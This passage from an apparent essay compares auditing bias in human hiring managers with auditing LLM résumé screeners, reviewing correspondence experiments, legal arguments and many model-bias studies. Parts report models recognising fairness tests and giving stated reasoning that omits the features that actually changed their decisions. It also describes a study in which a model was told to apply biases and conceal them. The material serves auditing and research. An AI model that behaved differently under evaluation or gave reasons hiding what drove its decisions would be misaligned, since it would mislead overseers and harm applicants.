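Sendhil Mullainathan worked on both the health model study and the résumé experiment in Boston and Chicago, and he compares the effort they took in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019). For the résumé experiment, the team invented applicants, collected job advertisements every day, faxed the résumés and set up telephone numbers with voicemail. It took months to get any data to analyse. The health model study was a statistical exercise, equivalent to asking hundreds of thousands of times what the model would do with a given patient.

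He found the same contrast in fixing the bias. The manufacturer could change its software, but the résumé experiment had not identified any particular firm as at fault, and training managers to overcome unconscious bias seems to have a modest effect at best.

A biased model can also expose bias in the people it learned from. In his lecture *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, Mullainathan (2019) discusses a résumé-screening model that Amazon reportedly abandoned because it was sexist. As he understands the news reports, the model predicted which résumés people would pick for interview, so abandoning it left the original hiring process in place.

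The comparison of effort is somewhat unfair to the résumé experiment, which needed nobody's permission and tested employers who might never have agreed to take part. The health study depended on a hospital's cooperation and confidential records. Mullainathan says in the lecture that researchers very rarely get to study an algorithm from the inside. Obermeyer and colleagues write that without such access, outsiders can document a disparity but can only guess at its mechanism.

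The two studies also examined different tasks, but testing a model takes much less work even when the task is the same. Anyone with access to an LLM that screens résumés could give it all 4,870 applications from Boston and Chicago in an afternoon, though they would learn only about that model, not about employers in the two cities.

### Consistent, replicable and flat

In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Yunsieg Kim and Eisler (2026) extend the argument from screening models to LLMs. They argue that disparate impact law suits algorithms better than the people it was written for, because algorithms are consistent, replicable and "flat". Their claim covers only disparities between protected groups. Pauline Kim, a different scholar, thinks that the law fits data-driven models poorly.

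A model applies the same criteria to everyone, which makes statistics about its decisions easier to interpret. A manager may judge the same résumé differently depending on the time of day, her mood or which applications she has just read, so a gap between groups in her decisions may be a consistent pattern or the result of unrelated accidents.

Replicability helps at each later stage of a case. A claimant must name the particular practice that caused the disparity, which is difficult when many managers each use their own discretion. A model is a single practice that an expert can run again. The employer then has to justify that model specifically, instead of appealing to its managers' good judgement. The claimant can also propose an alternative, such as leaving out one input, and measure the difference it makes, which nobody can do with a manager's reasoning.

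Kim and Eisler call a model "flat", meaning that it is one fixed process with one set of inputs and weights. A manager's decision mixes explicit criteria with unconscious bias, emotion and office culture, any of which could exclude people on its own. Kim and Eisler accept that even the developers of the largest models cannot fully explain a given answer. But a disparate impact claim starts with results, so the claimant can run the model and measure the gap between groups without knowing how the model works inside. An employer that cannot explain the model either will find it harder to show that the practice is job-related.

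This argument is strong for measuring a disparity but weaker for finding its cause. An LLM's bias has several possible sources, and being "flat" does not separate them.

Kim and Eisler admit that there have not been many successful lawsuits over algorithms, though one would expect them if algorithms are such good targets. They say this is because claimants lack information, not because the law is inadequate. Applicants often do not know that a model assessed them, and those who do know see only their own result. Kim and Eisler would allow testers to send invented applications, require employers to report outcomes by group, and give regulators a right to audit results.

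They concede that people who challenge managers' decisions also lack information. So they largely agree about what the applicant can see with Wachter and colleagues, who also want companies to produce standard figures. They present their proposals as an alternative to new law, but compulsory reporting would need a new rule, even if the definition of discrimination stayed the same.

### Whether a large language model meets the conditions

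The argument of Kleinberg and colleagues depends on the trainer, the screener and the training data being stored as fixed objects that investigators can inspect and experiment with. This excludes systems such as web search, which may retrain so quickly that nobody can reconstruct the version behind a particular result. The researchers warn that without proper safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. In a later paper, *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020), the same four again say the benefit depends on changes to legal and regulatory systems. Mullainathan wrote in 2019 that the necessary regulation did not exist, and called for stored data and a well-funded agency with trained auditors.

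A wholesaler that uses an LLM through a vendor will usually not have the model's training data. A court might order the vendor to produce the data, but Kleinberg and colleagues want to ask which past workers the builders included and how they measured performance. Those questions don't fit a general-purpose model, because the text used to train it is not a set of records on the wholesaler's clerks. The applicant's expert also could not realistically train a rival model on the same text, because this would cost far more than almost any hiring case is worth.

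The vendor's training objective is known in outline, but it is not the hiring outcome. The wholesaler added only an instruction to select the strongest candidates. Kleinberg and colleagues complain that when a manager says she chose people who seemed like "good workers", she could mean almost anything. An employer can now give a model an equally vague instruction without deciding whether a strong candidate is someone who sells more, stays longer or turns up on time.

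The instruction is written down, so an investigator can replace it with one that asks for the applicants likely to sell the most, and see whether more women are selected. This partly reproduces the test of outcomes, although nobody trained the model to predict sales at this firm. She can also remove the applicants' names, or compare another vendor's model. But she cannot work out how much of the gap between men and women comes from the chosen outcome, the inputs or the past cases, as she could with a screening model.

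The examiner's access also depends on two companies. To repeat the decisions, she needs the same version and settings of the model, the full instruction, and the résumés exactly as the model received them. The wholesaler can keep the instruction and the résumés, but the vendor usually controls the model. If the vendor has replaced or withdrawn that version, the examiner has much the same problem as with web search. She may be able to test the current version, but a different one rejected the applicant.

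Even with the right version, an LLM can give different answers to the same résumé, because the software usually chooses each piece of text partly at random. Suppose the model selects a résumé 60% of the time under a man's name and 50% under a woman's. If it is run once under each name, independently, there is a 30% chance that it selects only the man (0.6 × 0.5) and a 20% chance that it selects only the woman (0.4 × 0.5). There is a 50% chance that it treats them alike. Running the model once under each name therefore proves very little.

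Kim and Eisler reply that individual answers vary but come from a fixed distribution, so the pattern over many runs is stable. They cite an experiment by Jiafu An and colleagues on about 361,000 résumés, which they say found consistent disparities by race and sex. The arithmetic supports them, since with 1,000 runs under each name, a ten-point gap has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points and a z of about 4.5. Elsewhere they call algorithms' outputs deterministic, which is not generally true of LLMs, but their argument depends only on the averages being stable.

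The averages are stable only while the model, its settings and the instruction stay the same. Repeating one résumé a thousand times also does not show how the model treats other résumés, so an investigator needs a wide range of them as well as many runs. The model assessed the actual applicant only once, so an investigator could tell her that a man's name would have raised her chance of an interview from 50% to 60%, but not that she would have got one. If the manager had rejected her instead of the model, an investigator could not have given her even that estimate.

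## Whether a controlled test shows how a model behaves in use

An investigator can test the wholesaler's model much as Bertrand and Mullainathan tested employers in Boston and Chicago, by changing the name on a résumé and comparing the responses. The argument that models are easier to check depends largely on this experiment. It shows precisely how a model responds to the names, documents and instructions the investigator chose. The results are less certain to apply to the wholesaler's hiring, because the software there may use different documents, a different instruction or a different version of the model.

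### How the test works on a model

The investigator starts with a set of applications. She can build them from a template, which lets her control every detail, or alter real ones, which keeps the oddities of what people send. Most researchers signal race and sex with a name. In a template the name appears once, at the top, but a real application may repeat it and also use pronouns, so she has to find and change every clue.

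She then chooses whether to ask the model to rate each applicant on a scale, answer yes or no, or rank several applicants side by side. Because an LLM's answers vary from run to run, she either repeats each request many times or sets the "temperature", which controls the randomness, to zero. With some services, the answers vary even at zero.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used a simple version of the test on 14 models. They took about 6,000 advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and made four pairs of candidate profiles for each, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no. Only pairs in which the two candidates got different answers carry information about race. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave different answers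 in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. It chose the white name in 953 of these and the Black name in 443, so the gap was:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

McNemar's test asks whether chance could split the 1,396 pairs so unevenly:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Each model judged 48,048 profiles, about 60 times the number of applications that Kline and colleagues could send to each company.

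### Conflicting results

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used a public records request to obtain 1,373 real applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district, of which 801 included both a résumé and recorded interview answers. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Eight models then read the résumé and interview transcript, summarised the candidate and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones.

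In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues randomly assigned identities to about 361,000 résumés and asked models to score them. Women again got higher scores than similar men. But according to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Black men got lower scores, while the models overcorrected in favour of Black women. An investigator who compared only Black applicants with white ones could miss both effects, because they partly cancel out.

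*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can find the résumés closest to a job description. The University of Washington reported that these models favoured white names 85% of the time and women's names 11% of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over white men's.

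| Experiment | Task | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate real applications for teaching posts | Minority candidates generally higher | Women higher |
| An and colleagues | Score résumés with random identities | Black men lower, Black women higher | Women higher |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Match résumés to jobs | White names favoured | Men's names favoured |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Answer yes or no | White names ahead by 2.1 points | Men ahead by 1.9 points |
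| Gao and colleagues, later models | Answer yes or no | No gap, or Black names ahead by up to 3.0 points | No gap, or women ahead by up to 5.8 points |

Only some of the disagreement comes from testing different models. GPT-3.5 favoured white men in the yes-or-no test and women and minorities in the test with teaching applications. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two teams that tested exactly the same version of ChatGPT 3.5 on résumés. One found extensive bias by race and sex, while the other found neither kind but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

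The choice of résumés may explain part of this. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) asked a model to match freelancers to projects. They found little average discrimination against minority groups, but the model weighted the same qualifications differently for different groups. Suppose a model gives women more credit for a degree and men more credit for experience. The two effects might cancel out in a balanced set of test résumés. But if a wholesaler used the model and most of its applicants had experience and no degree, it would select more men.

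The employer's cut-off matters too. In GPT-3.5's ratings of the original applications, Gaebler and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic applicants got the top score of 5 more often than white applicants. White applicants more often scored at least 4, and the groups were nearly equal at 3 or above. The differences were imprecise with only 801 applicants, but they show that one set of ratings can produce several impact ratios. An investigator who doesn't know the wholesaler's cut-off can't tell which ratio applies.

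### Testing the tests

The form of the question might also explain why results conflict. In a 2026 study of charitable aid, Martin Lukk found that models favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the same reversal happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

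The researchers started with 12 applications in each field and made 40 copies of each under different names. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked applications in sets of four, with ties allowed. Some sets contained the same application under four names, one from each racial group, so any reader would see their purpose. In other sets, the researchers disguised the purpose by using four applications of different quality and rotating the names so that each group appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position.

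The researchers planned 36 comparisons, four for each combination of field and format. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white applicants, and women with men. At the 5% level, chance alone would make about two of the 36 look significant, so they corrected for the number of comparisons. None was significant after the correction, and the reversal did not appear. In hiring, Black names got ratings 0.047 points higher than white names, a nonsignificant difference about half the size of the advantage in the charity study. In the yes-or-no test, the selection rate for Black names was 0.2 percentage points lower than for white names, and the models selected 56% of applications overall.

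A test can also find no disparity because it is too weak to detect one, so Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size to the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. The analysis estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but neither estimate was distinguishable from zero.

The experiment was more sensitive to bias in yes-or-no decisions than in rankings. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, it had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about half a percentage point. Kline and colleagues found a gap of 2.1 points at large employers, so the experiment would very probably have detected a bias that large on these applications. After seeing the first results, the researchers added 12,000 more places to the hiring rankings and could then rule out a penalty for Black applicants as large as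 0.067 places, the largest ranking penalty in the charity study. In lending and triage, the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so a penalty of 0.067 could exist there undetected. The experiment used just 12 synthetic applications per field, with names as the only signal of race and sex.

### Obvious tests, ties and the order of the list

A model might behave well only because the request looks like a test. Joe Needham and colleagues had reported in 2025 that LLMs often detect evaluations. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asked what the request was for. The models identified every obvious set as a fairness test when choosing from a list of purposes, and 89% of these sets when answering in their own words.

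When given the list of purposes, the models also called 70% of the disguised sets fairness tests, and 74% of control sets in which all four names came from the same group. When they answered in their own words, they called only 2% of the disguised sets tests of fairness or bias. The list seems to have suggested the answer, and the disguise seems to have worked. What a model writes about a request afterwards also doesn't prove that it treated the request differently.

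Every model ranked all four applicants equally whenever their applications differed only in the name. The models did the same when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties alone do not show that they were hiding a preference. But they also called the sets with different hobbies fairness tests 89% of the time, so the experiment does not show whether the ties came from recognising a test or from reading nearly identical applications. An investigator cannot learn from these ties how a model would choose between the wholesaler's applicants, who all differ.

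Position in the list mattered about as much as any demographic trait. In the disguised sets, the first applicant gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, so position may not matter more. But an order effect can create a disparity between groups. If the wholesaler's software lists applicants alphabetically, those whose surnames come early get a small advantage, and such surnames are more common in some ethnic groups than in others. An investigator who shuffles the list, as she should to isolate the effect of a name, removes this problem from her test but not from the wholesaler's software.

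The manager may also favour the applications she reads first. An investigator can give a model the same four applications in all 24 possible orders and measure the effect of the order, but cannot do this with a manager who remembers them.

A mistake in the test design also nearly led Vohra and Ravikiran to report a bias that did not exist. When they reworded the instruction, Black names appeared to score 0.32 standard deviations lower than white names. They then noticed that their schedule had put Black names on weaker applications in that part of the experiment. When they compared scores for the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01.

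### Wording, indirect signals and new versions

Changing the wording has had little effect in hiring tests. The pattern in GPT-3.5's ratings of teachers persisted when Gaebler and colleagues rephrased the instruction, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. Vohra and Ravikiran also tried two new wordings in their experiment and found no real difference. Realistic detail about the employer may matter more, as Karvonen and Marks found when they tested anti-bias instructions.

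How a test signals group membership is a bigger problem. A name may suggest class as well as race to a model, just as it may to an employer, and it is only one of many signals. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models made covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect. Vohra and Ravikiran cite that work as finding that models respond more favorably when someone's group is stated explicitly than when it is conveyed indirectly. The models in the 2024 study are now old, and later models may behave differently. But Vohra and Ravikiran say their own results may not apply when dialect conveys race or sex, so current models' good results with names do not show that they are unbiased when the signal is dialect.

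This matters because many employers could remove the names. Gaebler and colleagues point out that if a system deletes names, pronouns and other clear signs of group membership before it rates anyone, a correspondence experiment based on those signs will detect no bias. The system could still select far fewer women, for example by marking down career breaks. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reviews research which found that the numbers software uses to represent people's professional biographies also encode their sex.

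Experiments on people have the same weakness, since they also rely mostly on names. With a model, an investigator can more easily vary other signals one at a time, such as dialect, a career break or a hobby, but she still has to think of the right signal to change.

A result can also go out of date. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's models favoured white names by 2.1 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.6 points in 2024, and showed no detectable gap in 2026. The researchers describe a reversal between generations, though the older generation consists of one model. Two of Meta's models from 2024 also differed, with the smaller favouring Black names by 3.0 points and the larger showing no racial gap.

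*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) gives a likely reason. It compares ten models before and after the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and conform to human preferences. This stage made the models' preference for women and Black candidates about five times as strong and more than doubled their penalty for disabled candidates. Each time a vendor retrains its model, the model's bias may therefore change all at once, possibly without any change the wholesaler can see, while a group of managers usually changes more gradually.

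### From a single answer to a working system

Most of these experiments test one answer to one request. But employers increasingly use agents, systems in which a model carries out a task in several steps, and bias could enter at any of them. An agent might, for example, look up information, take notes and pass them to another model.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, set out to measure whether LLM agents discriminate when they act. They gave four models synthetic applications for jobs, loans and medical care under six kinds of name, covering three racial groups and both sexes. They also varied the instruction, telling a model to decide directly, reason step by step, imagine a debate between two reviewers, or say whether it needed more information. However, the researchers stress that each condition is a single request to a model. The experiment includes no multi-step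 process, so its results show how models respond to instructions to deliberate, not how working agents behave.

Their first draft reported a substantial disparity that turned out to be a statistical mistake. They had measured the spread between the highest and lowest of six group scores and compared it with the difference between two runs of the same request. Six numbers drawn at random are further apart, from highest to lowest, than two are. For normally distributed scores, with no bias at all, the expected ratio is:

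(expected range of six) / (expected range of two) = 2.534 / 1.128 ≈ 2.25

The draft had found a ratio of about 2.4. Nearly all of the apparent disparity was this artefact.

After the correction, the 7,909 decisions gave 34 combinations of model, field and instruction to test, and four showed a significant difference between groups. All four were in hiring, and in each, white men's names had the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. One combination also failed the four-fifths rule, with selection rates of 50.0% for white men's names and 64.6% for Black women's, a ratio of 0.77. That result rests on only 24 applications, so it is weak evidence about any real employer. Asking the models to deliberate did not make the disparities grow steadily.

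There is less evidence on real multi-step systems. Morla and colleagues mention a credit-scoring simulation by Madigan and colleagues in which several agents together produced a bias that could not be traced to any one of them. If that happens in practice, an investigator could test each part of a biased hiring system and find nothing wrong.

*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) shows in four case studies how a system can pass a reasonable test and still treat groups unequally. The first, which is closest to the wholesaler's case, concerns a model that only summarises résumés for a manager, who makes the decision. The researchers generated 250 résumés for social workers, put a white, Black, Asian or Hispanic name on each, and had five small models summarise them. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, a standard measure of how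 much of a reference text a summary reproduces. Each model scored about the same for every group, and Llama-2-7B had the highest average.

The researchers then had another LLM play the hiring manager. When it read Llama-2-7B's summaries of résumés that were identical except for the names, it selected white candidates at a rate about five percentage points higher than Black or Hispanic candidates. With Gemma-2-2B's summaries, the largest gap was under two points. The bias fell considerably when the researchers hid the names from Llama-2-7B and gave them only to the simulated manager, which suggests that most of it came from the summaries. Real managers may react differently, but an employer who relied on the quality score would have chosen the more biased model.

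The other three studies are not about hiring, but the same problems could arise there. In the first, seven models each wrote 1,000 questions designed to provoke hostile answers about women, and the researchers put the questions to four chatbots. Llama3-8B looked the worst overall, but the best on the questions that Mistral-7B had written. In the second, Gemma-2-2B gave offensive answers about gay people more often than the larger Gemma-2-9B when each question came alone, but less often when the questions followed a conversation about mathematics or health. The third study tested an image generator with a control that users can adjust. At a low setting, the generator portrayed women of all groups about equally, but at higher settings it sexualised Latina women far more than others.

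A wholesaler may change a setting after an auditor leaves, or use the model in long sessions when the auditor tested it only with single requests. The auditor can repeat her test under these conditions if she knows about them.

Testing the model alone also leaves out the person who reads its advice. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 528 people that simulated AI recommendations with different degrees of racial bias. According to the University of Washington, participants showed little bias when they chose candidates without advice, but followed the AI's bias when they had its recommendations. Testing the wholesaler's manager on her own would therefore miss any bias she adopts from the model.

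### People and models in the same hiring game

Researchers have rarely given people and models exactly the same task. Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Chicago did so in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), using a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player fills 40 vacancies in an invented city, for jobs such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. Each vacancy has one applicant from each of four invented groups, called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. After each choice, the player learns whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this.

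A player who picks a Tufa doctor and sees her succeed may keep picking Tufas as doctors, and never find out that the others would have done just as well. To measure how far players sort the groups into different kinds of work, Wu and colleagues divided the jobs into four classes and calculated a stratification index:

SI = 2 − (average entropy of each group's jobs)

Entropy is 2 bits if a group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes and 0 if they are all in one. The index therefore runs from 0 for no sorting to 2 for complete sorting. Choosing at random gives an index of about 0.25, because a group has only about ten hires and they are rarely spread evenly.

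The 200 people in the comparison scored 0.84. The leading models of the time averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Newer and larger models generally sorted the groups more strongly, although they did better on a standard benchmark that asks single questions about stereotypes. The models did not start out preferring particular groups for particular jobs. Which group ended up in which jobs varied from game to game about as much as it did for people.

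An ordinary correspondence experiment would have missed this bias. When Wu and colleagues gave the models each vacancy separately, with no earlier results, the index ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, no more sorting than chance would produce. The bias appeared only as the models learned from their own decisions. It also appeared when the researchers ran two of the models as simple agents, which scored 1.11 and 1.42 on the index.

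The game is much simpler than hiring. Its players know nothing about applicants except their group, and they get immediate feedback, which few employers get. In a similar task about settling refugees, most models sorted people almost at random once each person's age and education were added. A wholesaler's model that reads each résumé with no record of earlier hires cannot learn this way, but one that keeps notes on how those hires turned out might.

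In this game, the cause is easier to find in a model than in a person. An investigator can replay the model's game from the fifth vacancy, report a failure instead of a success, and see whether the model still puts Tufas in the doctors' jobs. A person who has already played would remember what happened the first time.

Wang and colleagues compare people and models more broadly but less directly. They gave 29 models candidate profiles for 177 occupations and compared the results with those of earlier correspondence experiments on human employers. The figures below show how much more or less often equally qualified candidates got a favourable response. The figures for models are from after the later stage of training.

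| Comparison | Human employers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Black candidates against white | 32% less often | 9% more often |
| Disabled candidates against non-disabled | 41% less often | 6% less often |
| Women against men | 4% more often | 13% more often |

The models showed less bias than employers by race and disability, but more by sex. However, the profiles given to the models stated each candidate's race, sex and disability outright, while employers in correspondence experiments usually have to infer race from a name. If models respond more favorably when these traits are stated outright, some of the difference between models and employers comes from how the traits were presented.

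### What experiments on people cannot do

The main advantage of a field experiment on people is that it tests real decisions. The employers in Boston and Chicago believed the applicants were real and followed their usual procedures, so the results show how they actually behaved. Most experiments on LLMs instead test a copy of the model with an instruction the researchers wrote.

Experiments explain one manager's decisions much less well than a model's, because the manager would notice the test long before reading enough applications. Researchers also cannot retest a decision from last year under the same conditions, because the manager has read many more résumés since then. With a model, they can run as many applications as they need, and they can retest old decisions if someone has kept the version that made them.

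The wholesaler itself can avoid many of the problems in this section. It can run the test inside its own software, using résumés that applicants sent and its real instruction, cut-off and order of applicants. It can also repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. To include the manager's reaction, it would need an experiment on her as well. Even so, it would learn far more than from any test of the manager alone. The model is therefore easier to check than the manager for the wholesaler, and for a regulator or a court's expert with the same access.

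A researcher outside the company can test the public version of the model very precisely, but she may not know whether the wholesaler uses that version or what instruction it gives the model. She can also send the wholesaler matched applications, as Kline and colleagues did with large firms. That tests the whole process, whether a person or a model makes the decision. But she can send only a few before someone notices, and she can't tell from the replies whether the model or the manager caused a gap. A company that uses a model is therefore about as hard for her to check as one that doesn't.

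## Whether a model's inner workings or stated reasons reveal bias

A controlled test can show that a name changed a decision without showing how. Investigators can then ask for reasons or, if a model made the decision, examine the calculations behind it.

### How well people explain their own decisions

People can be sincerely wrong about their own reasons. The classic evidence is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), a review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which Kleinberg and colleagues cite. In one experiment, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position when the researchers asked for reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it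 directly.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often cannot observe what led them to a choice, so they give a cause that seems plausible. Psychologists call this confabulation when the person sincerely believes the explanation. Plausible reasons are often the true ones, but a manager who says she rejected a woman for lacking weekend experience may just be giving the reason a sensible manager would have had.

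Lawyers can still make progress because they do not have to rely on the manager's insight into herself. If she says that weekend experience decided the matter, a lawyer can ask why she invited men who had none, or why she never mentioned it in her interview notes. Colleagues can testify about what she said at the time, and emails written before the dispute may reveal a different reason. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), a woman whom an accounting firm had refused to make a partner cited the partners' written comments, one of which recommended "a course at charm school". These methods are much better at exposing open prejudice and invented excuses than at exposing a bias that the manager never noticed or expressed.

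### Why the weights do not contain a readable rule

A large model has billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An investigator who obtains them all will not find a rule such as "deduct two points for women". As the model reads a résumé, each layer uses its weights to produce activations, long lists of numbers that represent each piece of text in its context. Information about race or sex is usually spread over many of these numbers, each of which also helps to represent other things. This is the complexity Burrell described.

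Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, looked for the part of the activations that represents race in Gemma 2B Instruct, a small Google model. Their edits reduced bias most when they treated race as taking up 500 of the activations' 2,048 dimensions. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) mentions research by Yu and Ananiadou that identified more specialised parts of a model, individual "gender neurons". But finding a neuron that responds to gender does not show how the model uses gender in hiring decisions.

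A model can also infer an applicant's group from many cues at once. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that people associate with a particular ethnic group and sex. The models they tested identified ethnicity with F1 scores of at least 0.93 and sex with F1 scores of at least 0.91. F1 is a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

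An applicant's languages were enough to reveal ethnicity, but identifying sex took more cues. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.47 on sex when it saw only the applicant's languages, 0.77 when activities were added, 0.86 when volunteering was also included, and 0.98 with hobbies as well. An investigator who looked for a single revealing input would therefore miss most of what the model was using.

People did about as well. After seeing all the cues, 32 volunteers scored 0.96 on sex and 1.00 on ethnicity, so removing names does not hide an applicant's group from a manager either. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical cues, and most real résumés probably reveal less. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), a study of German résumés written by LLMs, stresses that a correct guess does not prove discrimination. In the Singapore experiment, however, the cues did affect the results, with Chinese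 and Caucasian cues generally ranking résumés highest and Malay and Indian cues lowest.

### Whether models mention what changed their answers

An LLM can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and "reasoning models" do this at length. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. They usually test this by adding a cue that changes the answer and checking whether the chain of thought includes the cue.

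Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they arranged the answers to example questions in a pattern or attributed an answer to an expert. These cues influenced the models' answers, but the reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

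Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions, and the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so an employer that stores only final answers would lose most of the acknowledgements. These percentages are uncertain because they depend on how responses are classified. When Young classified the same 10,276 responses in three ways, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

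Putting hints in quiz questions is a poor way to test how a model treats an applicant's sex. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested hiring decisions instead. They gave models real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names to signal race and sex, and added one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a bare request like those in earlier studies, the instructions worked, and interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by no more than about two percentage points in four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

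The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The instructions against discrimination stayed the same, but the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking commercial models to reason first removed the gap, but it returned when the request also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. They persisted when the researchers deleted the language about diversity from Meta's description.

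None of this appeared in the models' reasoning. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and neither method found any mention of race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its built-in reasoning, changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed. Its reasoning never cited either as a factor.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such omissions. One LLM reads 30 applications and suggests features that might matter. Another writes two versions of each application, one with a given feature and one without it, and the model under test decides on both. A feature counts as an unmentioned bias if it shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

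The researchers tested seven models on applications for jobs, loans and university places. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, mostly by three to five percentage points, and usually without mentioning this in their stated reasons. The method also revealed biases that earlier researchers had not thought to test for. QwQ-32B, for example, preferred Spanish speakers for a software engineering job whose description did not mention Spanish.

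A model's stated reasons can be convincing even when they omit what changed its decision. Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It treated his debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version, but decided in the other that his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, so an investigator has to compare the two to see the problem. That comparison isn't possible with a human manager who gives only one explanation.

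Arcuschin and colleagues checked their method by instructing a model to apply 40 biases and conceal them, and the method detected 34. It can only find biases that the first LLM suggests. They also use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, fair or unfair, so a detected bias is a reason to investigate further.

Mentioning race does not prove that it affected the decision, either. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up one race-related feature in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, but its responses about loan decisions often included a statement that such information was irrelevant. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, found that bias in five models' reasoning had only a moderate correlation with bias in their answers, generally below 0.6. They contrast the models with humans, but the shoppers' explanations of their stocking choices suggest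 that people are not so different.

Zaman and Srivastava think researchers have drawn too strong a conclusion from these omissions. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), they argue that an explanation can be incomplete without being false, because no short text could list everything that influenced a model's calculation. They had three small models answer the same questions many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4B but below 50% for the other two models. Repeating the questions made little difference when the hint came from metadata or black squares beside an answer.

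This gives investigators a reason to collect many explanations instead of one. But if a model marked an applicant down for being a woman, an explanation that mentions only her work experience doesn't help her, whether one calls it incomplete or unfaithful.

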